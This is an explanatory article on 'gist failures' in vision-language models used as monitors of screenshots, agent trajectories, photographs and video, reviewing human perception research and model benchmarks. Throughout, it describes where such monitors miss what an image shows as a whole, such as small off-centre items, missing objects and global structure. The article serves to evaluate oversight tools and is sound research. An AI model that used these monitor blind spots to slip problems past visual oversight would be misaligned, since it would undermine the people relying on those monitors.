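# Gist failures in vision-language models and the oversight of visual evidence

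## What is a gist failure?

A vision-language model is a program that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. People use such models as monitors, which examine evidence and flag what needs attention. Suppose a monitor is asked to describe a screenshot of an online order form. The page lists a customer's name, a delivery address, two office chairs, a total of $318 and the last four digits of a bank card. A red banner across the top shows that the payment has failed and the shop has not placed the order. The monitor correctly reports the name, address, chairs, total and card digits but leaves out the banner, so anyone who relied on its answer would assume that the order had gone through.

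That answer is a gist failure. The gist of an image or clip is what it shows as a whole, such as the kind of scene, the main event, or the overall state. An answer is a gist failure when it gets the details right but omits or misstates the gist. The answer above would also be a gist failure if it had listed every field and then added that the customer had completed the purchase.

### Errors that resemble it

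Even a small item can belong to the gist. The banner may fill less of the screen than the address, yet it changes what every other field means. If the payment had gone through and the answer had left out only a line of small print about returns, the monitor would have missed a small detail, and a reader would still know what had happened. A workable test is whether people with time to look would mention the item when asked what the page shows. A failure notice in small grey type at the foot of the page is a borderline case. It is still essential to understanding the state of the order, but it is no longer salient (conspicuous to a viewer who is not searching), and many people would overlook it too.

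A hallucination is a report of something absent, such as a discount code on a form that has none. The answer about the chairs contains no false statement, so checking each statement against the screenshot would not expose the problem. A hallucination can also misstate the gist, as when a model writes "Order confirmed" about a page with no confirmation on it.

A wrong inference comes after a correct description. If the monitor writes that the payment failed and then concludes that the shop will ship the chairs anyway, it has described the image correctly but reasoned badly about it. This distinction is harder to apply in practice because many monitors return only a verdict such as "task complete", which doesn't show whether the model left the banner out of its description or included it but gave it too little weight.

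Whether an omission is an error also depends on the instruction. A narrow instruction asks about one thing ("What is the delivery address?"), so an answer that gives only the address does what the user asked. An open instruction asks for everything notable, so leaving out the banner is plainly an error. People are also prone to miss conspicuous things while attending to something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness.

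### What people see in a glance

The word "gist" comes from research on human vision, where the usual finding is nearly the opposite of a gist failure. In *Meaning in visual search*, Potter (1975) showed viewers a sequence of pictures, at up to eight a second, and asked them to spot a target. Viewers who knew only a name for the target, such as "a boat", recognised it as accurately, and almost as quickly, as viewers who had seen the picture beforehand. A name doesn't specify a particular shape or colour to match, so the viewers must have understood some of each picture's meaning in about an eighth of a second.

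Potter's viewers knew what they were looking for. In *What do we perceive in a glance of a real-world scene?*, Fei-Fei, Iyer and colleagues (2007) gave viewers no target, so their experiment is closer to an open instruction. They showed 22 students 90 greyscale photographs of everyday places, each for between 27 and 500 milliseconds, and immediately covered each one with a patterned image to cut off further processing. The students then typed what they had seen, and five other people checked the 1,980 descriptions against a list of 105 attributes. At 107 milliseconds, roughly the length of one eye fixation, the students named offices, streets, restaurants and household rooms about as well as they did at 500. They also recognised sports and social interactions. Human gist still has errors. The students did worse on some particulars, especially dogs and cats, and at short exposures they tended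 to describe indoor scenes as outdoor ones.

People can recognise some overall properties of a scene before they can name what kind of scene it is. Greene and Oliva (2009), in *The Briefest of Glances*, measured how long an image must stay on screen for people to classify it correctly 75% of the time. The thresholds ranged from 19 to 67 milliseconds. People needed less time to judge a global property, such as whether a place was a large space or one they could move through, than to tell a mountain from a lake. According to the review *To Grasp the World at a Glance*, people who see an image for 20 to 100 milliseconds can grasp its main theme but report little detail. Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *Generating metamers of human scene understanding*, asked 45 people whether a generated picture showed the same scene as one they had just glimpsed. Their answers depended mainly on the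 coarse structure that people see in peripheral vision, though sharp detail at the centre of gaze also contributed.

These studies do not share an exact definition of gist. Fei-Fei and colleagues note that no definition is commonly accepted, and they treat what people see in a glance as the gist. *Attention in natural scenes* points out that this definition makes it circular to claim that people see gist quickly. Defining gist by what the image shows as a whole avoids the circularity, but then someone has to decide what the image shows.

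*Web pages* (Jahanian, Keshvari and Rosenholtz, 2018) dealt with that problem for screenshots by first asking people to judge them with no time limit. Five observers sorted 379 web pages into ten types, such as news, shopping and blogs, and the researchers kept the 334 pages on which at least four of the five agreed with the intended label. New participants then saw each page for 120 milliseconds and chose the right type 47% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Turning the text upside down lowered this only to 43%, so most of the performance came from something other than reading. Participants could also tell whether the menu was at the top or the side (85% correct, compared with 50% for guessing), but they were much worse at telling whether the page had an advertisement (65%).

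Human performance at a glance is therefore a lower benchmark for monitors on screenshots than on photographs. In *Exploring website gist through rapid serial visual presentation*, Owens, Chaparro and Palmer (2019) found that participants could detect a type of website from about 140 milliseconds of exposure, but for most types performance fell when the researchers shrank or blurred the pages until individual elements were indistinct. They concluded that people recognise websites more by their elements than by how those elements are arranged. Both teams also tested only the type of page, not its state. Noticing that a payment has failed is a different task from recognising a shopping page at a glance, so the fair comparison for a monitor is a person with time to read.

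### Large letters made of small ones

Photographs are an imperfect test of whether a viewer has taken in the whole picture, because the parts often reveal what the whole is. Võ (2026), in *Scene Perception*, describes a "scene grammar", the learned rules about which objects belong where. A shower implies a bathroom, for example, so a viewer or a model could name the room from that one object without having taken in the rest of the picture.

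Navon (1977), in *Forest Before Trees*, got round this with figures in which the whole and the parts are independent. His stimuli were large letters built from small ones, and psychologists now call them Navon figures. Here is an H made of S's:

```
S       S
S       S
S       S
S S S S S
S       S
S       S
S       S
```

The small letters in a Navon figure do not reveal which large letter they form. Navon hypothesized that perception moves from overall structure to detail, so that "a scene is decomposed rather than built up". In one experiment, people pressed a key to show whether they had heard the letter H or S while a figure flashed on a screen. They responded more slowly when the large letter conflicted with the spoken one, but the small letters had no effect. Only three participants noticed the small letters. The others guessed afterwards that the figures were made of dots or blocks.

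In the next experiment Navon told 14 people which level to report. Each figure appeared for 40 milliseconds before a field of dots replaced it. The other level could show the same letter (consistent), the opposite letter (conflicting) or a rectangle (neutral). The average response times, in milliseconds, were:

| Letter to report | Neutral | Consistent | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 462 | 471 | 477 |
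| Small | 573 | 581 | 664 |

People responded over 100 milliseconds faster to the large letter. They could also ignore the small letters, but not the large one they formed. A conflicting large letter slowed responses to the small ones by 83 milliseconds compared with a consistent one, while conflicting small letters slowed responses to the large one by 6 milliseconds, which was not statistically significant.

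Navon's last experiment replaced letters with patterns of nine squares in three clusters, and asked whether two patterns were the same. When the patterns appeared one after the other, people detected 88% of differences in the overall arrangement and 72% of differences within the clusters. When both appeared at once, the figures were 80% and 54%. People judged the same small clusters accurately when they were shown alone, so small size does not explain the gap.

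The effect still replicates. *Task-specific associations between holistic processing and individual differences in face memory*, published in 2026, reports average response times among 202 people of 480 milliseconds for the large level and 502 for the small one, with no significant difference between East Asian and Western participants. This 22-millisecond advantage is much smaller than Navon's, though the tasks differ.

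### When people see the parts first

People tend to perceive the whole before its parts, but this tendency has known limits. Navon conceded that someone close enough to the forest will probably see a tree. He also conceded that the whole was always larger than its parts in his figures, so relative size might explain some of the result. His follow-up, *The forest revisited* (1981), found that whether the effect appears, and how strongly, depends mainly on how large the figure looks and where it falls on the retina. The effect may also reverse in older people, according to the background literature in *Computerized Open-Source Navon Test (COSNaT)*, a set of norms for the Italian population.

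Whether people perceive the whole first also depends on the content. *Letters in the forest* reports that the advantage of the whole disappears for letters, but not for other shapes, under conditions that resemble reading. This exception is relevant to screenshots, which consist largely of text. In photographs, *Animal Detection Precedes Access to Scene Category* found that people's eyes move to an animal before they can act on the type of place it is in. Even Fei-Fei and colleagues, whose participants named scenes quickly, found little sign that people recognise scenes before objects once they recognise either.

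The closest human counterpart to a gist failure is simultanagnosia, a disorder, usually after brain damage, in which a person can identify single objects but cannot combine them into a scene. *Seeing without a Scene* describes how the neuropsychologist Lynn Robertson asked a patient with Bálint syndrome, a condition that includes simultanagnosia, to describe Navon figures. In repeated tests over several months, the patient named only the small letters, whatever the size of the figure. The review *A world unglued* reports that longer viewing does not help such patients. A model's answer can likewise describe every part correctly but leave out the scene they form. This similarity is not evidence of a shared cause, because a model produces its answers through a very different process.

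### How a vision-language model turns an image into text

In a common design, the software first resizes the image and cuts it into a grid of small squares called patches. A 336-by-336-pixel image cut into patches 14 pixels wide gives 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. A patch from the order form might hold two letters of the customer's name or a corner of the red banner.

The patches then go into the vision encoder, a neural network that converts each one into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds information about the patch's position. Over many layers, the encoder updates each vector using the others, an operation called attention. By the last layer, the vector for a patch in the address field can also carry information about the banner. The encoder needs this mixing to represent anything larger than a patch.

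The projection, usually a small network, then converts the encoder's vectors into visual tokens, which are vectors in the format that the language model uses for words. The language model processes these tokens together with the instruction text and produces an answer one word, or piece of a word, at a time.

Some models merge neighbouring vectors to save computation, some cut a large screenshot into tiles and encode each separately, and some have no separate encoder. For video, the software typically selects a limited number of frames, encodes each, and passes all the visual tokens to the language model in order.

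No step in this sequence corresponds to a first glance. The encoder processes all the patches at once, so Navon's question of which level is processed first has no direct equivalent. Researchers can only compare whether the model answers correctly at each level. The standard design also has no step in which the model must state what the image shows as a whole. The gist appears in the answer only if the visual tokens encode it and the language model then puts it into words, and either could fail.

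### What monitors look at

Screenshots are the most recent of the three kinds of evidence considered here. A computer-using agent is a model that operates a screen, mouse and keyboard on someone's behalf. Each run produces a trajectory, which is the record of the agent's actions and screenshots. A second model may act as a judge, a monitor that decides whether the agent completed its task properly. The gist of a screenshot is usually a state, such as whether an order went through. With a still photograph, the monitor must judge a scene or an event, for example when it checks a picture attached to an insurance claim. In video, the gist may be an event that no single frame shows. If a worker walks towards a ladder in one frame and lies beside it in another, the worker has probably fallen.

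A monitor's miss rate is the share of real problems it does not flag, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. If 50 of 1,000 screenshots show a real problem and the monitor flags 45 of those 50, its miss rate is 10%. If it also flags 19 of the 950 harmless ones, its false-alarm rate is 2%.

Neither the miss rate nor the false-alarm rate measures gist failure. A monitor that overlooks the gist of a harmless holiday photograph has made a gist failure but has not missed a problem. A monitor can get the gist right and still miss a problem in a detail, such as one wrong digit in the account number on a completed payment. A misstated gist can also cause a false alarm, as when a monitor mistakes a fire drill for a fire.

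### Counting gist failures

To measure gist failure directly, an evaluator has to make two judgements about every answer: whether it got the details right and whether it got the gist right. Suppose someone does this for 400 images, with these invented results:

| | Details right | Details wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gist right | 300 | 40 |
| Gist wrong | 36 | 24 |

The gist-failure rate is the share of answers with correct details that miss the gist. Here 336 answers have correct details and 36 of them miss the gist, so the rate is 36/336, or 10.7%. The rate excludes the 24 answers that got everything wrong. Those errors may come from a blurred image or a generally weak model, and a reviewer who checks a few details might catch them, whereas the same check would pass all 36 gist failures because their details are correct.

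The rate depends on how strictly the evaluator marks answers, so two evaluations can report different rates for the same model without either being wrong. If one wrong digit makes the details wrong, fewer answers enter the denominator. If "a web page" counts as an adequate gist for the failed payment, fewer answers count as failures.

Most benchmarks, the standard test sets researchers use to compare models, do not report the gist-failure rate. They typically give a single accuracy over many questions, or a score for how well a description matches a reference. Even separate scores for gist and details would not be enough to calculate the rate. In the example, the model gets the gist right on 340 images (85%) and the details right on 336 (84%). If the 60 images with a missed gist were all among the 64 with wrong details, the gist-failure rate would be zero. If they were all among the 336 with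 correct details, it would be 60/336, or 17.9%.

The evidence on gist failure is mostly indirect. It comes from tests of scene recognition, of figures whose parts do not reveal the whole, of what models leave out of their descriptions, and of how often a judge agrees with people about an agent's run. A low score on any of these tests shows that a model misses the whole under some conditions. It measures the rate of gist failure only if the researchers also checked, image by image, that the model got the details right.

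## How often do models miss the gist of ordinary photographs?

Recent vision-language models seldom miss the gist of an ordinary photograph when asked for it. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) provides the best evidence, comparing people with nine models released between 2017 and 2025. To find scenes that a list of objects would not explain, ten research assistants picked 100 film stills whose meaning depends on social interaction or complex behaviour. Another 100 images came from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs in which any people are mostly walking, sitting or talking.

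Twenty people described each image, and 50 others voted for the descriptions that fitted best. The winning description became the reference. From the remaining 19, the researchers kept the four with the most votes and the four with the fewest as human benchmarks. They asked the newer models for something very close to the gist, a one-sentence best guess at "what might be happening in this scene", and told them to leave out objects that did not help to explain the scene.

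The researchers scored each description by using a language model to turn it and the reference into vectors, then taking the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is close to 1 when two sentences mean nearly the same thing. These scores agreed with individual human raters better than the raters agreed with each other.

The four older models roughly matched the bottom-ranked people on the everyday photographs but did significantly worse than those people on the film stills. The five newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, came close to the top-ranked people on both sets. The film stills might have been in the models' training data, so the researchers repeated the test with 100 images of their own that had not been online when the models were released. The newer models again performed close to people.

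Descriptions of a still of a boy getting an injection show how much model output changed between 2017 and 2024. The 2017 model generated "A young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man", which includes some of what is in the frame but omits the injection. A 2024 model generated a description of a medical professional giving an injection to a young patient, who was reacting energetically.

### What kinds of mistake remain

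Murlidaran and Eckstein also sorted the mistakes by type. In some, a model failed to detect an object in the reference description, mistook an object for something else, or hallucinated. In others, which they call scene understanding errors, the model recognised a relevant object but left it out of its description. They identified these errors in the newer models by asking follow-up questions, such as whether the person next to the wall was holding anything and, if so, what. Gemini, for example, left a hospital ward out of one description but identified it correctly when asked.

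The hospital ward error is close to a gist failure, because the model had the information and did not report it. The newer models made few errors of this kind on either set of images. This category differs from gist failure, though, because it covers the omission of any recognised object that appears in the reference description, even one a reader could do without.

Only the fifth type, the "spatial dependence error", remained common in the newer models. To measure it, the researchers covered a third of each image at a time, in three positions, and recorded how much each covering changed the descriptions. They counted an error when a model's pattern of changes differed sharply from people's. The error concerns which parts of the image a description depends on, so the description itself may still be good. Across all nine models, descriptions with this error had an average similarity of 0.56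 to the reference, compared with 0.71 for descriptions with no error and 0.47 for those that left out something the model had recognised.

The results support a low rate of missed gists but don't establish how low it is. If a model got all 100 test images right, its true error rate on such images could still be as high as 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, a monitor checking 10,000 photographs would misread about 300.

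Scoring by similarity can also hide a missed event. In one MS-COCO photograph, according to the human description, a wave is throwing a man backwards off his surfboard. The 2024 model described a surfer in brightly coloured shorts "maneuvering his board on a breaking wave". Murlidaran and Eckstein present this pair as an example of agreement, and both descriptions mention a surfer, a board and a wave. But if the man is falling, the model misstated what was happening to him.

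### Naming a place and knowing what one could do there

The gist of many photographs is the kind of place they show. In *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text*, Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of 18 models with those of 2,043 people on 15 tasks about 40 photographs of real places. The photographs came from the researchers' own unpublished collection, so no model could have trained on them. Some tasks were factual, such as naming the type of scene in one word, listing ten things in it, or describing it well enough for someone to pick out the photograph. Others were about what a person could do there, where they could sit, how the place would smell, how safe it would feel, or how it might look five minutes later.

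Many of these questions have no correct answer, so the researchers measured whether a model's answers fell within the normal spread of human ones:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{d - L}{U - L}$$

Here *d* is the typical difference in meaning between the model's answers and people's. *L* is the difference between one person's answer and the average of everyone else's for the same photograph. *U* is the 95th percentile of the difference between people's answers about one photograph and the average answers about others. A distance of 0 means that the model's answers are as close to people's as people's are to each other, and a distance of 1 means that they are about as far from people's as if they described a different photograph.

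On the factual tasks, the models came close to the human level, with a distance of about 0.18, but reliably fell short of it. Some of the remaining gap may be due to style, since the models wrote 56 words on average and people wrote 14. On questions about what one could do in the scene, the distance was about 0.17 higher. Better prompts brought the models closer to people on feelings, sensations and predictions, but not on possible actions, where newer models were also no better than older ones.

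This weakness matters because, as Greene and Oliva found, people can tell at a glance whether they could move through a place. For a safety inspector, the gist of a photograph of a corridor may be that boxes block the way out. A model could correctly list the corridor, the boxes and the exit sign without mentioning that the way out is blocked.

Rosenberg and colleagues also replaced the photographs with detailed written accounts of the layout. This did not help six of the models describe where to walk or sit, and their average distance from the original human answers rose from 0.16 to 0.22. People who worked from the same text stayed closer to those answers, at 0.11. The models' difficulty therefore seems to lie at least partly in reasoning about the space rather than seeing it.

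On the factual tasks, 1.2% of the distances in this study were greater than 1, compared with 6.2% for possible actions and 8.6% for sensations. The 1.2% is not a rate of missed gists, because it counts only cases in which a model's answers had almost nothing to do with the picture, and gist failures are usually subtler. An answer that described a kitchen's cupboards and worktop but left out the fire on the stove would still be closer to that kitchen than to a beach. Each distance also summarises many answers to one photograph, so an occasional bad answer would barely change it.

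### Which objects matter most

Two descriptions can agree even though they depend on different parts of the image. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Perception*, looked for such differences object by object, using 19 models and 307 photographs of everyday scenes. Their method, which they call Counterfactual Semantic Saliency, works as follows:

1. GPT-4o lists the objects in a photograph, leaving out background such as sky, sea, ground and walls.
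2. A second model outlines each object. The software merges neighbouring objects of the same kind, such as candles arranged in a heart, and discards anything that covers more than 30% of the image.
3. An image generator removes one object at a time and fills the gap. Human checkers confirm that the object has gone. Each scene has between three and six edited versions, 1,306 in all.
4. People and models describe the original and the edited versions, following the same one-sentence instruction that Murlidaran and Eckstein used. No person sees more than one version of a scene.
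5. A language model turns the descriptions into vectors, and the researchers calculate how far the meaning has moved.

The score for an object *o* is

$$\text{CSS}(o) = 1 - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\cos(d_j, d'_k)$$

where each *d* is the vector for a description of the original photograph, each *d′* is the vector for a description of the version without the object, and *N* is the number of descriptions of each (five per model). The formula compares every description from before the removal with every description from after it, averages the similarities and subtracts the result from 1.

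Suppose a photograph shows a desk with a laptop and a mug. Without the mug, people and models still describe someone's home office. The average similarity is 0.95, so the mug scores 0.05. Without the laptop, they describe an empty desk. The similarity drops to 0.60, so the laptop scores 0.40 and is the more important object.

Models gave the highest score to the same object as people did in 57% to 65% of the scenes. One group of people predicted another group's top object 73% of the time, which is the fair comparison for the models. Choosing at random would succeed about 25% of the time, given the number of objects in each scene, so the models were between two thirds and five sixths of the way from chance to human agreement. Models also agreed less with people on the ranking of the full set of objects than groups of people agreed with each other. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau,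 where 1 means an identical order) was 0.37 to 0.51 for models and 0.58 between groups of people.

*Semantic Saliency from Multi-Modal Large Language Model Scene Understanding Maps* (Wen, Skaza and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same scenes, put GPT-5.4 at 63%. In its eye-tracking data, people looked at the objects that the models ranked first for about as long as at objects chosen by a program trained on human eye movements. The models' priorities therefore broadly match people's but differ in a consistent way.

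### Size bias and the fishing rod

Object size accounts for part of that difference. Wen and colleagues correlated the objects' scores with four properties: how large the object was, how close to the centre it was, how strongly it stood out in contrast and colour, and whether it was a person. Size, position and contrast influenced the models' descriptions more than people's, while whether the object was a person influenced them less.

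Models with a larger excess size bias tended to agree less with people about the most important object (a correlation of −0.61 across the 19 models). The other three properties had no significant relationship with agreement. Size bias is therefore the best-supported explanation for the gap, although this correlation cannot establish that it is the cause.

The paper's main example is a photograph that includes a fishing rod and a large white bird. When the researchers removed the rod, people's descriptions changed from fishing equipment to "a bunch of trash", because they needed the rod to make sense of everything around it. None of the 19 models ranked the rod first. Wen and colleagues attribute this to size bias, because the bird covers a much larger area than the rod and removing the bird changed the models' descriptions more.

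They also offer a less damning explanation. Without the rod, the models could often still infer from the other objects that the scene was about fishing. Sometimes they described a removed object as though it were still there. A correct inference arguably shows better scene understanding than the human participants showed, while describing an absent rod is a hallucination. The score doesn't distinguish them, because in both cases the description hardly changes and the rod appears unimportant.

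Neither explanation implies that the models misdescribed the original photograph. The method compares a model's descriptions of a photograph with its descriptions of an edited version, without checking whether either set is correct. A model could describe all 307 photographs perfectly and still agree with people about the top object in only 60% of them. These results therefore don't show that models miss the main content of 35% to 43% of photographs.

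The researchers narrowed the test further by excluding backgrounds and anything that covers more than 30% of the image, which leaves out much of what makes a place a beach or a street. This was reasonable, because removing the sea from a beach would require the image generator to invent most of a new picture. But the rule would probably also exclude floodwater across a road or smoke that fills a room.

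The follow-up study describes other problems with removing objects one at a time. If a birthday party has a cake, candles and party hats, the scene still looks like a birthday party without any one of them, so each object scores low even though together they define the scene. If the generator removes a table but leaves the bottles that were on it, the new description may mention bottles floating in mid-air, and the table will score high for the wrong reason. Because of these problems, "most important object" is less well defined than the percentages make it seem, but they affect the human rankings as well, so they do not explain the gap between people and models.

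The study is more useful as a guide to where gist failures might occur. If size bias carries over to what a model mentions, the risky photographs are those in which something small or off-centre changes the meaning of the whole, such as a picture of a large, tidy warehouse with a person lying on the floor at the edge. Models also give people less weight, which makes that case more worrying, but Wen and colleagues did not test whether models leave such things out.

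### When something in the photograph is wrong

A monitor usually has to catch anomalies. *CAVE* (Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) collects 309 images that contain them, along with 52 normal ones, from Reddit forums on subjects such as workplace hazards and minor annoyances. Most people posted the anomalous images because of the anomaly, so it is often part of the gist. But the anomalies range from safety hazards to a single tile laid upside down, and the typical one covers only 16% of the image.

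The researchers asked eight models to describe any anomalies they could find. GPT-4o did best. It found 50% of the 334 anomalies that human annotators had identified, and 52% of the anomalies it reported matched one of them. Prompting it to reason in stages raised its F1 score, which combines those two measures, from 51% to 57%. In many of the false reports, the model treated something normal as odd. One Qwen model, for example, reported a star beside the "1" button in a lift as an anomaly, though such a star commonly marks the ground floor.

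GPT-4o did much better on artificial anomalies, finding 85% of those in WHOOPS, a set of strange AI-generated images. The scenes in WHOOPS are simpler, and the odd element tends to be prominent. Real photographs have more clutter and more things that merely look suspicious.

The models rarely lacked the necessary knowledge. When the researchers told them what the anomaly was, each of the eight could explain why it was odd more than 80% of the time. GPT-4o could explain 85% of the anomalies it had missed. Similarly, in the hospital ward case, the model recognized what the image showed but did not report it. Here, though, the models had clear instructions to look for anything unusual.

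CAVE helps somewhat to separate main content from detail, because annotators rated how severe, surprising and hard to spot each anomaly was. GPT-4o tended to find the surprising and obvious anomalies, and the ones it missed were more often mild or subtle. If gist failure were the main problem, one would expect the opposite overall trend, with GPT-4o missing obvious and important things while catching small ones.

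The results by type of anomaly are less reassuring. Detection was highest for odd pieces of text, at 56%, but only about 28% for missing objects and 29% for breaks in a pattern. To notice a missing object or an uneven row, a model has to compare several parts of the image or know what should be there. Bhagwatkar and colleagues point out that sets of artificial anomalies rarely include either kind. High scores on those sets are therefore not evidence that a model can detect them.

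The eight models date from 2024 and early 2025, so a 50% detection rate is probably too pessimistic for newer ones.

### Essential facts and fine details

*PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how much models have improved since then, and it comes closer than the other studies to scoring main content and detail separately. Its benchmark has 1,038 images crowded with information, in seven categories, and each image has about ten yes-or-no criteria. About four are "Must-Right" criteria, which cover essential facts, and the other six are "Easy-Wrong" criteria, which cover details that models often miss or invent. A language model checks each description against the criteria. A description that fails any Must-Right criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of Easy-Wrong criteria it meets.

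These are the average scores, in per cent, for five of the 25 models:

| Model | Natural scenes | Screens and interfaces | All seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 79.2 | 59.1 | 70.1 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 78.9 | 54.1 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 68.5 | 54.8 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.4 | 62.6 | 60.8 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 23.9 | 7.0 | 12.6 |

The leading models scored more than three times as high on natural scenes as the 2024 version of GPT-4o. Most models did better on natural scenes than on screens, so good results on photographs may not carry over to screenshots. GPT-5.4, however, scored slightly higher on screens.

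Models could get these low scores without often missing the gist. For natural scenes, the essential facts include spatial relations and the attributes of objects, so a description could fail for putting a bicycle on the wrong side of a door. Requiring every essential fact to be right also lowers the pass rate. A model that gets each of four independent facts right 95% of the time will get all four right only 81% of the time. Wei and colleagues found that models met most individual criteria but passed the full set of Must-Right criteria much less often. They call the difference a "reliability gap", and at least some of it follows from this arithmetic.

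In the same study, scores on essential facts and scores on details rose together almost perfectly across six models (R² of about 0.98), so there is no sign of a model that is good at details but poor at essential facts. However, a gist failure happens on a single image, and a correlation across models doesn't show how often that happens. The scoring rule gives zero both to an answer that gets every detail right but one essential fact wrong and to an answer that gets everything wrong. Counting those two cases separately would give an approximate gist-failure rate, provided that the essential facts described the gist.

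The way the researchers chose the images may also make the models look better than they are. Three leading models wrote and revised the reference descriptions together. The researchers discarded any image on which the models could not agree, and human annotators then checked the rest. A photograph that one of those models understood and another misread was therefore less likely to enter the benchmark, even though it would be a good test of gist failure.

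## Can models see structure that only the whole image shows?

A model can often name a scene from a single object, so a good description of a photograph is weak evidence that the model has taken in the whole picture. Several research groups have therefore built tests that depend on global structure, meaning properties that no small part of an image reveals, such as whether two regions are connected. Models from 2024 and 2025 did badly on most of these tests, sometimes no better than guessing. The strongest models of late 2026 do much better on similar tasks but still fail at some that people find easy.

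### A test without local clues

Local clues are hard to remove. A model can tell a square from a circle by finding one corner, even when the task seems to test perception of overall shape. Mazes have a similar weakness, because a model can stop once it finds one open route, without considering the rest of the maze. In *TopoPerception*, Zhou, Zheng and Zhao (2025) tried to avoid both problems by using topology, the mathematical study of properties that don't change when a shape is stretched or bent. These include whether a figure is in one piece, how many holes it has, and whether one thing lies inside another.

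Each image starts from a grid of points, which a program joins at random into a tree, a network that connects every point without forming a loop. Removing any link would split the tree in two, and adding one would close a loop, but the altered patch would look like many others in the same image, so inspecting one spot closely does not help. The images fall into three classes that differ in their topology. The easiest images are only 29 pixels wide, and the number of possible images grows so fast with grid size that a model could not memorise them all.

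Every image comes with the same multiple-choice question, with five options, A to E. Options B, C and D each describe one of the three classes, while A and E are never correct. Because the wording never changes, a model cannot work out the answer from the question alone. A model that guesses evenly among all five options will be right 20% of the time, and one that guesses evenly among B, C and D will be right 33.3% of the time. A model that always answers C will also be right 33.3% of the time, because each class makes up a third of the images.

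Zhou and colleagues tested seven models on 300 of the easiest images and published the results in November 2025:

| Model | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.0 |
| o4-mini | 19.7 |
| o3 | 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.7 |

No model scored above 33.3%. The pattern of answers is even stronger evidence of failure, because each model chose the five options in nearly the same proportions whichever class of image it received. Both Gemini models, for example, strongly favoured C. The models' answers therefore carried almost no information about the image.

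The test shows less clearly why the models did no better than guessing. A model that could see the structure but did not understand the options would get the same result, and Zhou and colleagues gave the models no worked examples.

They also report that stronger models did worse than weaker ones from the same company, and suggest that reasoning in words might distort what a model perceives. The evidence for this is weak. With 300 images per model, a gap of less than about 7 percentage points could easily be chance. The gap is 2.7 points between the two Gemini models, 5.7 between the two Claude models, and 2.3 between GPT-4o and o4-mini. Only o3 shows a larger gap, scoring 10 points below GPT-4o and 7.7 below o4-mini.

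Even o3's result has a simpler explanation, which is that it strongly favoured option A. If a model's answers do not depend on the image, its expected accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{p_B + p_C + p_D}{3}$$

where each *p* is the share of its answers that went to that option. An accuracy of 12% implies that o3 chose B, C or D only about 36% of the time. Its low score reflects a preference for a wrong option, so it is not evidence that o3 perceived less than the other models.

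### Words hidden in landscapes

HC-Bench is a modern counterpart to Navon's figures, the large letters built from small ones. In *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) used an image generator to make its 112 scenes, such as a busy street or a mountain lake, whose parts together form a large word or object. Half contain text, in the Latin alphabet or other scripts such as Chinese, and the rest contain objects such as faces, animals and vehicles. The researchers adjusted how strongly the hidden shape affected the scene, so that people could perceive the shape but the scene still looked natural.

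Li and colleagues reported in June 2025 that eleven models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, almost always missed the hidden content. They asked each model what was in the picture and whether anything else was hidden there. Scores ranged from 0 to 5.36%, and the highest score meant finding 3 of the 56 hidden objects. Even when the researchers then named the word or object and asked whether it was present, no model scored above 11%. Worked examples and instructions to zoom or adjust the contrast made almost no difference.

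When the researchers shrank each picture to between 32 and 128 pixels and asked the original question again, the models got 91% to 100% right. They could evidently recognise the words and objects, but not in the full-size pictures.

People may also need help seeing the hidden content in these pictures. Li and colleagues illustrate how a person can find it by squinting or viewing the picture from a distance, but they report no human scores. The content spans the whole picture but may not stand out. Someone who glanced at one of these pictures and described it as a busy street would arguably have given its gist.

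The models' failure is harder to excuse when they are told that something may be hidden. A person given that hint could step back from the screen. But in the standard design, an instruction to zoom out does not change the visual tokens, so a model needs a tool that resizes the image to follow it.

HC-Bench doesn't provide a gist-failure rate, because the researchers scored only the hidden content. They did not check whether each model had described the visible scene correctly.

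### Comparing, jumping and tracing

Viewers can see other global properties only by combining information from distant parts of an image. In *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, Berman and Deng (2025) tested models on three ways of doing this in April and May 2025. They gave every model worked examples, so a low score is less likely to mean that the model misunderstood the question.

In one task, models saw an object made of two to six simple shapes, then a second image in which the whole object had moved, turned or changed size. In half of the pairs, one of the shapes had also shifted relative to the others. The models had to decide whether the object was still the same. None did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

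Three models (o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) scored 12 to 17 points higher on two variants, one in which the component shapes did not have to touch and one in which the object as a whole stayed still. Comparing separate items may be easier for them than judging one connected object. They still scored more than 25 points below the human score.

A second task required the model to jump between points in a grid of coloured shapes, each with a label naming another shape. Starting from a given shape, the model had to follow the labels for two, three or four steps and report the colour of the last shape. Guessing among the 11 colours would succeed about 9% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 scored well above that, while most other models were close to it.

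The three models that Berman and Deng checked each read a sample label correctly in all 20 trials, so reading the labels was not their main obstacle. The models had trouble recovering from mistakes. After a wrong turn, about 30% of labels named a shape that was not in the grid. A person would recognize this as a sign that something had gone wrong, but the researchers saw no model use it to correct itself.

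Of the three tasks, wire tracing comes closest to the definition of global structure. The model had to name the component at the other end of a particular wire in a circuit diagram. If every wire had its own colour, a model could match the colours at the two ends without following the wire. When all the wires were the same colour, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 27%, compared with about 14% for guessing.

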